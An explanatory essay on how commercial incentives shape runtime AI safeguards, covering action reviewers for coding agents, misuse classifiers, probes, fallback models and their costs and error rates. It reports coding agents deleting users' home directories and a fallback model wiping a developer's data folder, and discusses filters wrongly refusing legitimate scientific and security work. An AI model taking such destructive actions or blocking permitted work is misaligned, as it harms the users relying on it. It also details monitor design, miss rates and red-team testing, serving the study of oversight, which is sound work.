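# How commercial incentives shape runtime AI safeguards and users' trust in them

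## Runtime safeguards and the people they affect

A runtime safeguard is an automated check that acts while someone is using an AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop models and sell access to them, run such checks on users' requests, the models' answers, and the actions the models take when they operate a computer. The checks use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI model that can run commands as well as write text) to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of its own agents' mistakes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting called auto mode holds the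 command back until a second model has checked it. The second model receives the programmer's messages and the agent's commands, and first answers only yes or no on whether to block. If it answers yes, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning at length. Here it should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent is told of the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task.

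These checks use tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and usually bill model use. Each check sends part of the session's transcript and the pending command to the second model, and the programmer waits for the result. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the documentation page for these settings, separate calls to the second model count toward usage on enterprise accounts and on accounts that reach the model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic stopped charging for these calls on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and now pays for the computing itself.

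### Checks around a model, and training inside it

Developers also make models safer through training, which changes the model itself, for instance so that it declines certain requests or asks before deleting anything. A runtime safeguard operates outside the model, so the company can tighten it overnight, relax it for one customer, or charge for it without changing the model. It can also catch unsafe behavior that training did not prevent. In auto mode, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the checking model so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the check's result.

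The monitor is the part of a safeguard that makes judgments. A monitor that sorts its input into categories, such as allow and block, is a classifier, and it may be a full language model. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, which avoids running a second model. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. It uses no tokens because it enforces fixed limits without judging anything.

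### Four types of safeguard

Filters on requests and answers are the runtime safeguards that most people encounter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes classifiers that run on every request to the company's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. They check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so a person can trigger one with text they never typed. A filter can also interrupt an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells software developers to discard any part of the answer they have already received.

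Some safeguards review an agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and OpenAI has a counterpart for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews an action only when Codex asks to go outside its sandbox, for example to reach a blocked network address. Auto mode isn't limited to such requests, but it also skips routine work, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and Codex stops what it was doing.

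A fallback answers a blocked request with a different model, usually a less capable one. When a filter on Opus 5.5 flags a request about breaking into computer systems, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Opus 5 answers flagged requests about sensitive biology. Anthropic's own apps show the user a notice and name the model that wrote the reply. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. A fallback can turn into routing, the wider practice of automatically choosing which model answers a message. After a fallback in an API conversation, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour, so the customer avoids repeated, predictable refusals.

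Account-based access rules depend on who is asking. Security professionals whose defensive work repeatedly triggers the filters can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and research organisations can apply to a similar programme for the life sciences. Those accepted face fewer restrictions on some models, though the cyber programme does not cover Opus 5.5. Anthropic also says it is adding "account trust signals" to its filters, so the same question may be treated differently depending on the account. In practice, these types of safeguard combine. For example, a filter flags a request and a fallback answers it, but the same request from a verified account might trigger neither.

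### What a check costs and how it errs

AI companies charge separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens; an ordinary web page is about 2,500 tokens. Monitors read a long transcript and return a word or a short paragraph, so their cost depends mostly on the price of input.

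Cached input greatly reduces that price. When a model has already processed a stretch of text, the company can store the result and reuse it at a discount. Suppose a check reads a 20,000-token transcript on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model at $2 per million input tokens. Reading the transcript afresh costs 4 cents, while reading it from the cache costs a fifth of a cent. A hundred checks on the same text would cost $4 without caching and about 25 cents with it, including the one-off charge for storing the text, provided the stored copy stays valid throughout. Auto mode's design takes advantage of this discount, since the second, slower pass reads almost exactly what the first pass has just read.

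Whether a customer notices the cost of a safeguard check depends on the plan. On a metered plan, the customer pays for each token, so a billed check adds to the invoice. A subscription has a fixed fee and a usage limit, so a check may use up some of the allowance instead. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* lists a $20-a-month subscription whose limit can be extended with credits, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that automatic review "can add to Codex usage".

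Engineers measure the extra computing a monitor needs as compute overhead, a percentage of the computing used to serve the request. If answering a request takes 100 units of computing and checking it takes 5, the overhead is 5%. A company can run a monitor with a large overhead without raising its prices, or charge a lot for one with a small overhead, so customers cannot work out the overhead from their bill alone.

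The other drawback of monitors is that they make errors. A false positive is a legitimate request or action that a monitor blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Reducing one rate tends to raise the other, as happened in Anthropic's early tests of auto mode. The quick first pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of known dangerous ones. Adding the slower second pass cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17%. The set of dangerous actions had only 52 entries, so 17% means about nine misses, and the true rate could well be quite different.

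A false positive also does more harm in some settings than in others. In auto mode, the agent usually has to make one more attempt by another route. A toxicologist whose question triggers a filter may get an answer from a weaker model, or no answer at all.

### Whom a safeguard protects

Safeguards differ in whose loss they prevent, and it makes sense to expect that users' readiness to pay will depend on it.

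A reviewer of agent actions mainly protects the user. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted people's home directories (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. A user might reasonably pay to prevent such a loss. But these losses are rare, while the safeguards are a constant nuisance, and many people decline protection even when it takes only a few clicks. By Anthropic's count in the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

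Filters against biological weapons and cyberattacks mainly protect people outside the conversation. An honest virologist benefits, like everybody else, from the filter on other people's questions but gains nothing from the filter on their own. Economists would call the harm an externality. Because it falls on outsiders, individual customers have little reason to buy the protection, even if they would vote for it. Users are likely to be most suspicious of how broadly these filters block requests. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work and beneficial life-sciences research can trigger its filters.

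Some safeguards mainly protect the seller. One of Anthropic's filters blocks requests for the model's full internal reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation (training one model on another's output). Another blocks requests for help developing competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Users whose requests are refused get no obvious benefit and can easily see the seller's interest. There is also a public-interest argument for preventing distillation, since the copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but that argument is harder to make to someone who has just been refused an answer.

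A safeguard that mainly protects one party can also benefit others. Stopping an agent from wiping a company's database also protects that company's customers, and a filter against cyberattacks also helps the seller avoid a scandal. This overlap can make users suspicious, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the seller was more concerned with protecting itself or other people.

Protections for different people can also conflict. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) describes how developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. When Fable started a safety review of the script, Anthropic's software flagged the material as risky and switched the work to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a test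 that deleted Guillemot's data folder and a week's work. The switch may have contributed, though it is impossible to know whether Fable would have avoided the mistake. A fallback that keeps a strong model away from dangerous material also gives the user a weaker one, sometimes in the middle of a delicate job.

### Effectiveness and perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is users' belief, correct or not, that a safeguard serves its stated purpose and is applied fairly. Effectiveness is the share of the targeted harm that the safeguard prevents, which tests on dangerous actions can measure. Either can be high while the other is low.

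OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex may be an example of a useful check that users doubt. By OpenAI's own account, sessions under Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval, and the reviewer still catches many of the actions people would want stopped. On OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reported that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the customer had chosen, in a month with 12,092 turns in all. The customer asked whether the reviews counted against paid limits and how to turn them off. Another user explained what the reviewer does but still called the volume worrying. One thread is little evidence of how common such doubts are, but it shows that users can doubt a safeguard even when it protects them, so whom a check protects cannot fully explain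 distrust.

Conversely, a check can fail even when people have little reason to distrust it. Approving each command by hand seems to be an example, since the user makes the decision and no company's motive is involved. Anthropic had a research vendor test this on 1,053 paid testers, who worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be narrower in real work, because Anthropic sells auto mode and the testers, in a practice environment, had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at stake. The testers' catch rate also fell over the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

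## Why a company pays for a safeguard, and how much

A company could always run a larger, slower and stricter monitor than the one it ships. How far it goes depends on what it stands to lose, and a simple model adds up the expected losses for each request:

*c* + *fL* + *mhs*

The first term, *c*, is what the monitor costs the company to run. The second term covers friction, where *f* is the chance that the monitor blocks legitimate use and *L* is the business the company loses when it does. The last term covers harm, where *m* is the chance that harm gets through, *h* is the size of the harm, and *s* is the share of it that falls on the company through lawsuits, fines or departing customers. The rest of the harm is an externality. A company interested only in profit picks the monitor with the lowest total. A company whose managers also care about harm to outsiders behaves as though *s* were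 higher.

Since most requests are harmless, *m* is far smaller than the monitor's false-negative rate. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses a tenth of those, *m* is one in a million.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is choosing between a cheap, lax monitor and an expensive, strict one. Each wrongly blocked request costs the company $2 in lost business. Each harm that gets through does $5,000 of damage, of which the company bears 10%. These figures and those in the table, which covers a million requests, are invented.

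| | Lax monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost (*c*) | $500 | $2,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Business lost (*fL*) | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Harms that get through | 4 | 1 |
| Total damage (*mh*) | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Company's share of the damage (*mhs*) | $2,000 | $500 |
| **Company's total** | **$4,500** | **$6,500** |

The lax monitor saves the company $2,000, so a profit-seeking company chooses it. But the strict one would prevent $15,000 of damage for an extra $3,500 in computing and lost business, so society as a whole would be better off with it.

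Once the company bears more than about 23% of the damage, the strict monitor becomes its cheaper choice. At 30%, for instance, the lax monitor costs the company $8,500 and the strict one $7,500.

Now suppose that customers pay for the monitor, so that *c* disappears from the company's sum. At a 10% share of the damage the lax monitor still wins, but only by $500, and the tipping point falls from 23% to about 13%. If the company's share were 20%, the choice of monitor would depend entirely on who paid for it. (Customers who notice the charge may leave, in which case some of the cost comes back as lost business.)

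A markup on checks changes the result again. If the company charges customers 50% more than each check costs to run, it earns $250 on the lax monitor and $1,000 on the strict one. The strict monitor now costs the company less overall, $3,500 against $3,750, and its share of the damage is still 10%. The strict monitor prevents more harm, but the company prefers it because it earns money on checks, not because it has become more careful. An outsider who saw only the stricter monitor couldn't tell why the company chose it.

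The company also undercounts the damage done by its false positives, because *L* covers only the business it loses. If a toxicologist wastes an afternoon on refusals but keeps paying, the company loses nothing. A seller whose customers have nowhere else to go therefore has little financial reason to avoid blocking legitimate requests. Companies ignore some of the harm from filtering too little and some of the harm from filtering too much, and which omission is larger varies by filter, so the model doesn't imply that they always filter too little.

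A company cannot lose more than it has, so it cannot pay in full for the very largest harms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing for its share sale warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's money on hand at $131 billion, which would cover about an eighth of a trillion-dollar disaster. Because *s* shrinks once *h* exceeds what a company can pay, a company guided by profit alone would underinvest in preventing such disasters even if courts held it fully liable.

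### Buying a service you cannot judge

In the example, the company knows all the numbers, but its customers know hardly any of them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services like this credence goods, because the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether the service was necessary. In car repair, the usual example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

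*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) explains that two conditions produce the problem. The seller knows more than the buyer, and it is cheaper for one party to do both the diagnosis and the repair. Runtime safeguards meet both conditions. The AI company decides whether a request needs checking, does the checking and, on some plans, charges for it, and by then it is too late for the customer to get a second opinion.

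*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways such a seller can go wrong. The first is overtreatment, which means providing an expensive service where a cheap one would do. A monitor might overtreat by having a large model review a command that a fixed rule could have cleared. The customer sees the command go through but can't tell whether the review made any difference.

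Undertreatment means providing less than the problem requires, such as a quick classifier where only a careful review would catch the danger. A garage's customer notices it because the car still doesn't start, but undertreatment by a monitor is much harder to notice. Most of an agent's actions are safe anyway, so a useless monitor looks fine for a long time. When a misuse filter fails, the victim is usually someone the customer doesn't know.

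Overcharging means billing for a service the customer didn't get. An AI company could charge for a check that never ran, or for a large model's review when it used only a small probe.

Studies of other trades give good reason to take these temptations seriously. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US government survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. A similar test for monitors would compare how heavily a company checks its own engineers' agents with how heavily it checks its customers' agents.

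### Prices that keep a seller honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can keep sellers of credence goods honest if customers are alike, if each customer stays with the seller who made the diagnosis, and if either the seller is liable for giving too little treatment or the customer can verify which treatment was given.

With verification alone, a company's recommendation depends on its prices. Suppose a light check costs the company 1 cent to run and a heavy one costs 4 cents. If it charges 2 cents and 5 cents, it earns 1 cent either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong check. If it charges 50% more than each check costs, it earns half a cent on the light check and 2 cents on the heavy one, so it will always recommend the heavy one. Billing by the token creates the same incentive whenever the price per token includes a fixed percentage markup.

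A flat subscription has the opposite effect. The company pays 3 cents more to run the heavy check and collects nothing extra for it, so it has an incentive to check too little. When a company absorbs the cost of its checks, as Anthropic now does for auto mode on some plans, users have more reason to worry about skimping than about padding, which is a reasonable suspicion when the company bills for checks at a profit.

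These results are fragile. When Chiu and Karni let customers differ in their patience and in how costly they find it to seek a second opinion, and gave the two sellers queues of varying length, no honest equilibrium remained. AI customers certainly differ, since a security researcher and a student writing an essay need very different checks. Darby and Karni, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer read them, also linked unnecessary work to sellers with idle capacity, and charging for work not done to sellers with more demand than they can meet. Anthropic looks more like the second kind of seller, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, which makes needless checks a little less plausible.

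Customers also have little ability to verify their bills at present. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives a provider a financial reason to overstate the number of tokens, and that users cannot prove it has done so. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that customers pay for internal steps they can neither observe nor contest. Both papers describe an opportunity to cheat, but neither documents a company charging for a check it didn't run. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the parties involved in each model call sign records of it, and that an auditor match those records to the bill. That would deal with overcharging, but it wouldn't settle whether a check was needed.

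Filters against misuse fit a second kind of credence good better. Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna as examples. Shoppers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, because the tuna tastes the same either way. A customer who wants an AI company to keep its model away from bioweapon makers is in the same position, and has to rely on the company's word or an outside inspection.

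### What research on content moderation can and cannot tell us

How a company earns its money may also affect how strictly it polices its users. The closest economic research on this concerns social media. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a platform whose users write posts and read other people's. Posts range from 0, the mildest, to 1, the most extreme. People with extreme views get more out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cut-off and removes everything above it, which loses some extreme users and gains some mild ones. Its revenue depends on the number of users if it relies on advertising, and on that number multiplied by the fee if it charges for subscriptions.

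The ad-funded platform moderates in more circumstances than the subscription platform, but removes less when it does. If reading is worth 0.3 on the model's scale and users care little about posting, the ad-funded platform sets its cut-off at about 0.77 and the subscription platform at about 0.45. The subscription fee explains both differences. It drives away mild users, and those who remain mind extreme posts less, so the subscription platform has less to gain from moderating. But if it does moderate, it can also lower its fee, which brings mild users back and makes strict moderation more profitable.

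Liu and colleagues then looked at 103 real platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. The ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive policies. Liu and colleagues treat this as preliminary support. That seems right, because a comparison of written policies cannot rule out other differences between the platforms as explanations.

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) finds that an ad-funded platform is likely to moderate less than is best for society when advertisers and users both favour unsafe content, and more than is best when their preferences conflict.

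People on a social network benefit from moderation because they read one another's posts, but chatbot users don't read one another's conversations. We therefore can't conclude from social media that AI companies that depend on subscriptions will filter rarely but harshly. In Liu and colleagues' model, a platform moderates only if its users care more about reading than about posting. Taken literally, that gives an AI company no reason to filter misuse under either revenue model. AI companies do filter misuse, so they must have reasons that the model leaves out, either the share of harm that falls on them or motives other than profit. The reviewers that check a coding agent's actions are closer to the social media case, since the paying user benefits from them.

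The model also leaves out the cost of the computing needed to answer users. On a flat plan, a refusal saves the company that cost, but on a metered plan it may lose the company a sale, so the same false positive can have a different *L* depending on the plan. If a heavy user on a flat plan cancels in annoyance, the company might even save more than it loses.

A single scale from mild to extreme also cannot describe dangerous knowledge, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and no cut-off will separate them. Companies partly address this problem by considering who is asking, which the model does not include.

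Liu and colleagues find that an ad-funded platform may not want better moderation technology, because more accurate removal can shrink its audience. This result probably doesn't apply to AI safeguards. In the model of *c*, *f* and *m*, a classifier that makes fewer errors of both kinds at the same cost lowers the company's total on any plan, unless the company earns a lot from the people misusing its product.

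Advertising has recently become a source of revenue for AI services. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, cite OpenAI's report that ChatGPT's advertising had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of August 2026. Advertisers may now push for stricter filters, as they have on social media, though a brand has less to fear from a conversation that only one person sees. The effect on spending on safeguards is harder to predict. In Ji and colleagues' model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, while middle-tier plans get worse. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds that more profitable advertising reduces a platform's investment in quality. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, find that competition pushes AI services towards answers without ads. These models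 cover quality of service and leave out safeguards, so they apply here only if users count protection as part of quality.

### What makes harm expensive for the company

Liability raises *s* most directly. In August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that the suit contributed to the decision, although bad publicity alone might have had the same effect.

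Companies can also use contracts to bring *s* back down. Anthropic's contract for schools makes the customer responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit its purpose, and for warning its own users that the answers may be false. The clause is reasonable, since a school knows its pupils better than Anthropic does, but it also moves some of the expected harm onto the school. It doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, so it protects the company least when a misuse filter fails.

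Regulators can fine a company for harm without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. For a year at that pace, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, or more than a quarter of adjusted operating profit. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Neither law requires a particular monitor, and the size of a maximum fine is weak evidence of how often a regulator will impose it.

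Business customers can give a company a reason to invest in safety even when no harm falls on it directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the harm falls on the agency rather than the provider. The provider still spends money on safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may spend too little, because it bargains with each agency separately and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety, but separate bargaining doesn't produce that outcome.

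In this model the provider invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token. But the firms in Tsoy's model pay a fixed subscription fee on top of the computing cost of every token, whereas on a consumer plan the AI company bears the computing cost. Tsoy also models extra safety training, which is assumed never to make the product less useful, while a monitor can block legitimate work. The finding that business buyers reward safety probably applies to monitors too, at least where the buyer would suffer from the accident, but the result about subscriptions may well not.

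Reputation is the hardest of these forces to measure. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing an Axios report, notes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in early 2026, after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. That is some evidence that the public rewards a company for standing on principle, but poor evidence that it rewards good filters, because a well-tuned classifier is much harder to see than a public quarrel with a government. People also download a free app more readily than they pay for one.

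### Rivals and launch dates

Competition mainly affects *L*, because a blocked customer can leave if a rival's model will answer the question. If each wrongful block in the invented example cost the company $5 instead of $2, the company would have to bear about 43% of the damage, rather than 23%, before the strict monitor paid off. Competition can also help by discouraging careless blocking. Unfortunately, it discourages necessary strictness too, because customers can't easily tell whether a refusal was careless or necessary.

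*L* is hard to observe from outside. An AI company can see how many customers cancel after a refusal, while outsiders mostly have anecdotes. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to the quality of its models compared with its rivals', so the slowdown is not clear evidence that caution lost it business.

There is more evidence about the pressure to launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which in the terms used here means a low *s*.

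Anthropic cited competition as its reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, in February 2026. The policy had contained a commitment that could stop a release. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how the new version replaced that commitment with published goals that the company grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world gains little if one careful company stops and the others don't.

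Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company that judges its own safety case can always find it convincing if it badly wants to launch. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race, telling Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. A law that bound every company would weaken Kaplan's argument, because customers would have fewer lax competitors to turn to.

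A company can resist the strong pressure to launch. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company that feared only lawsuits and fines might have done the same, so the decision doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gives to harm to other people.

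## The cost of filters against dangerous misuse

Anthropic has published figures on the computing power that its filters against biological, chemical and cyber misuse require and on the harmless requests they block. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the computing power the filters required fell from about a quarter of that needed to answer a request to about a hundredth. Wrongly blocked requests have been harder to reduce, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic accepted more of them to start selling a new model sooner.

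### How a classifier screens a conversation

Anthropic's filters start from a written list of rules, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rules on chemical weapons that permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and researchers train a smaller model to tell the two kinds apart. To change what the filter blocks, they edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

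An input classifier reads each request in full and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the main model never answers. Otherwise the main model starts writing, while an output classifier reads each token as it appears and estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful. If that estimate crosses a threshold, the answer is cut off. Moving the thresholds changes how much the filter blocks, but not how much computing it does.

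The computation a classifier adds depends mainly on its size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Processing one token takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to that number. Each stretch of text passes through one of the two classifiers, so if each is a quarter of the main model's size, together they add about a quarter to the computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the added computation at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, guards Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized one. A small classifier can run alongside the main model, so it need not delay the first word of the response.

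A filter adds a smaller percentage of overhead to a model that uses more computing. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes 100 units of computing to answer a request and the filter takes 25, the overhead is 25%. On a model that takes 500 units, the same filter adds 5%. Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude Opus 4 as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would suggest an overhead of about 5%. But prices include a profit margin, and if Opus 4 took only twice as much computing as Sonnet, the overhead would be 12.5%. An overhead percentage therefore means little unless the company names the model it applies to.

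The same filter adds proportionally more to the cost of running a cheap model. For a model that takes 50 units to answer, the overhead would be 50%. Companies therefore have a financial reason to keep their heaviest filters for their most capable models, which also contain the most dangerous knowledge. The lower relative overhead on expensive models may not last, though. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resist misuse better, so a company may want a bigger classifier for a more dangerous model.

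### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype that was far too strict to sell. They trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model, which by the reasoning above should roughly double the computing needed. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past the prototype, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten dangerous test questions. But it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

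The second version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for Sonnet without the filter. It increased computing by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from the cost per token on a sample of real queries, assuming an efficient set-up with caching. The rounder figure of 25% probably comes from the same estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, which makes about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could easily be 50% higher.

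That version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. Covering more subjects therefore seems to have more than quadrupled the rate of wrong blocks, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Refusals also rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole, so a chemistry teacher might be blocked more often than the average suggests.

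### Probes that reuse the model's own work

A separate classifier reads text that the main model has already read. Much of that work is a duplicate, and a probe avoids it.

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. Normally the software uses them to produce the next word and then discards them. A linear probe also uses them to score how harmful the exchange looks, by multiplying each number by a weight learned from examples and adding up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with running a separate classifier, using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier needs about 8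 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes, which need little computing, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining just the last layer of the main model as a classifier worked slightly better than a separate classifier that would have added 25% to the computing. They had not yet tested either method against people deliberately trying to defeat it, which is the most important test for a misuse filter.

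By January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had a better way of training probes. On some 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had sought dangerous information, their probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A company that relied on the probe alone would save nearly all the computing the classifier needs, but it would refuse more of these questions.

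### A cheap check first, an expensive one when needed

The January 2026 system avoids this problem because the probe never refuses anything by itself. The probe scores every exchange and sends only those with high scores to a Haiku 4.5 classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. If the probe raises a false alarm, the company uses a little more computing and the user may wait slightly longer, but the user loses the answer only if the combined score is also wrongly high.

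The compute overhead of a system like this is

(*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂) / *C*

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *p* is the share of exchanges that go on to the second, *c*₂ is the cost of the second check, and *C* is the cost of answering with the main model.

Suppose that *C* is 100 units, the probe costs 0.1 and the classifier costs 25. The probe in the January 2026 system escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The average exchange then needs 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5 units, so the overhead is about 1.5%. Running the classifier on everything would cost 25%. (The 5.5% is a measured figure. The costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the sizes of its models secret.)

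The formula also shows how much the overhead depends on the first check. Before the probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had tried a small language model as the first check. It was about a third of the size of the second classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. In the same illustrative units, the first check takes 8.3 and the second adds 2.5, for an overhead of 10.8%. The first check accounts for 77% of that because it has to read everything, which matches the paper's figure. Replacing the small model with a probe cuts the overhead to about 1.5%, a sevenfold reduction, close to the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

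The share *p* depends on what customers use the model for. At a firm where the probe flagged half of all exchanges, the overhead in this example would be 12.6%. Overhead can be low on average across all traffic but high for a few customers, who are likely to be the chemists and security researchers whom the filter also blocks most often.

OpenAI has used a similar two-step arrangement. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and only conversations that do get a more expensive check. The formula applies here too, but *p* would be the share of all conversations that are about biology, including homework questions, whereas Anthropic's probe tries to pick out exchanges that look harmful. Anthropic's percentages therefore can't be applied to OpenAI or Google DeepMind without knowing the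 equivalent values for their filters and models.

### How much the 2026 system saved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs, setting the computing cost of the older type of filter at 100.

| Filter | Computing cost | Refusals, as a share of real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (the older type) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
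| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is measured against the design in the second row. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built that design themselves, and it cost one and a half times as much as the older type. Compared with the older type, the saving is about 29-fold. That is still very large, but it applies only to the filter, which never cost more than a fraction of what it cost to run the model.

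Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The earlier figure of 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model, so the change of model could account for some of the drop. But a 29-fold cut would by itself reduce 23.7% to about 0.8%, so most of the improvement probably comes from the filter.

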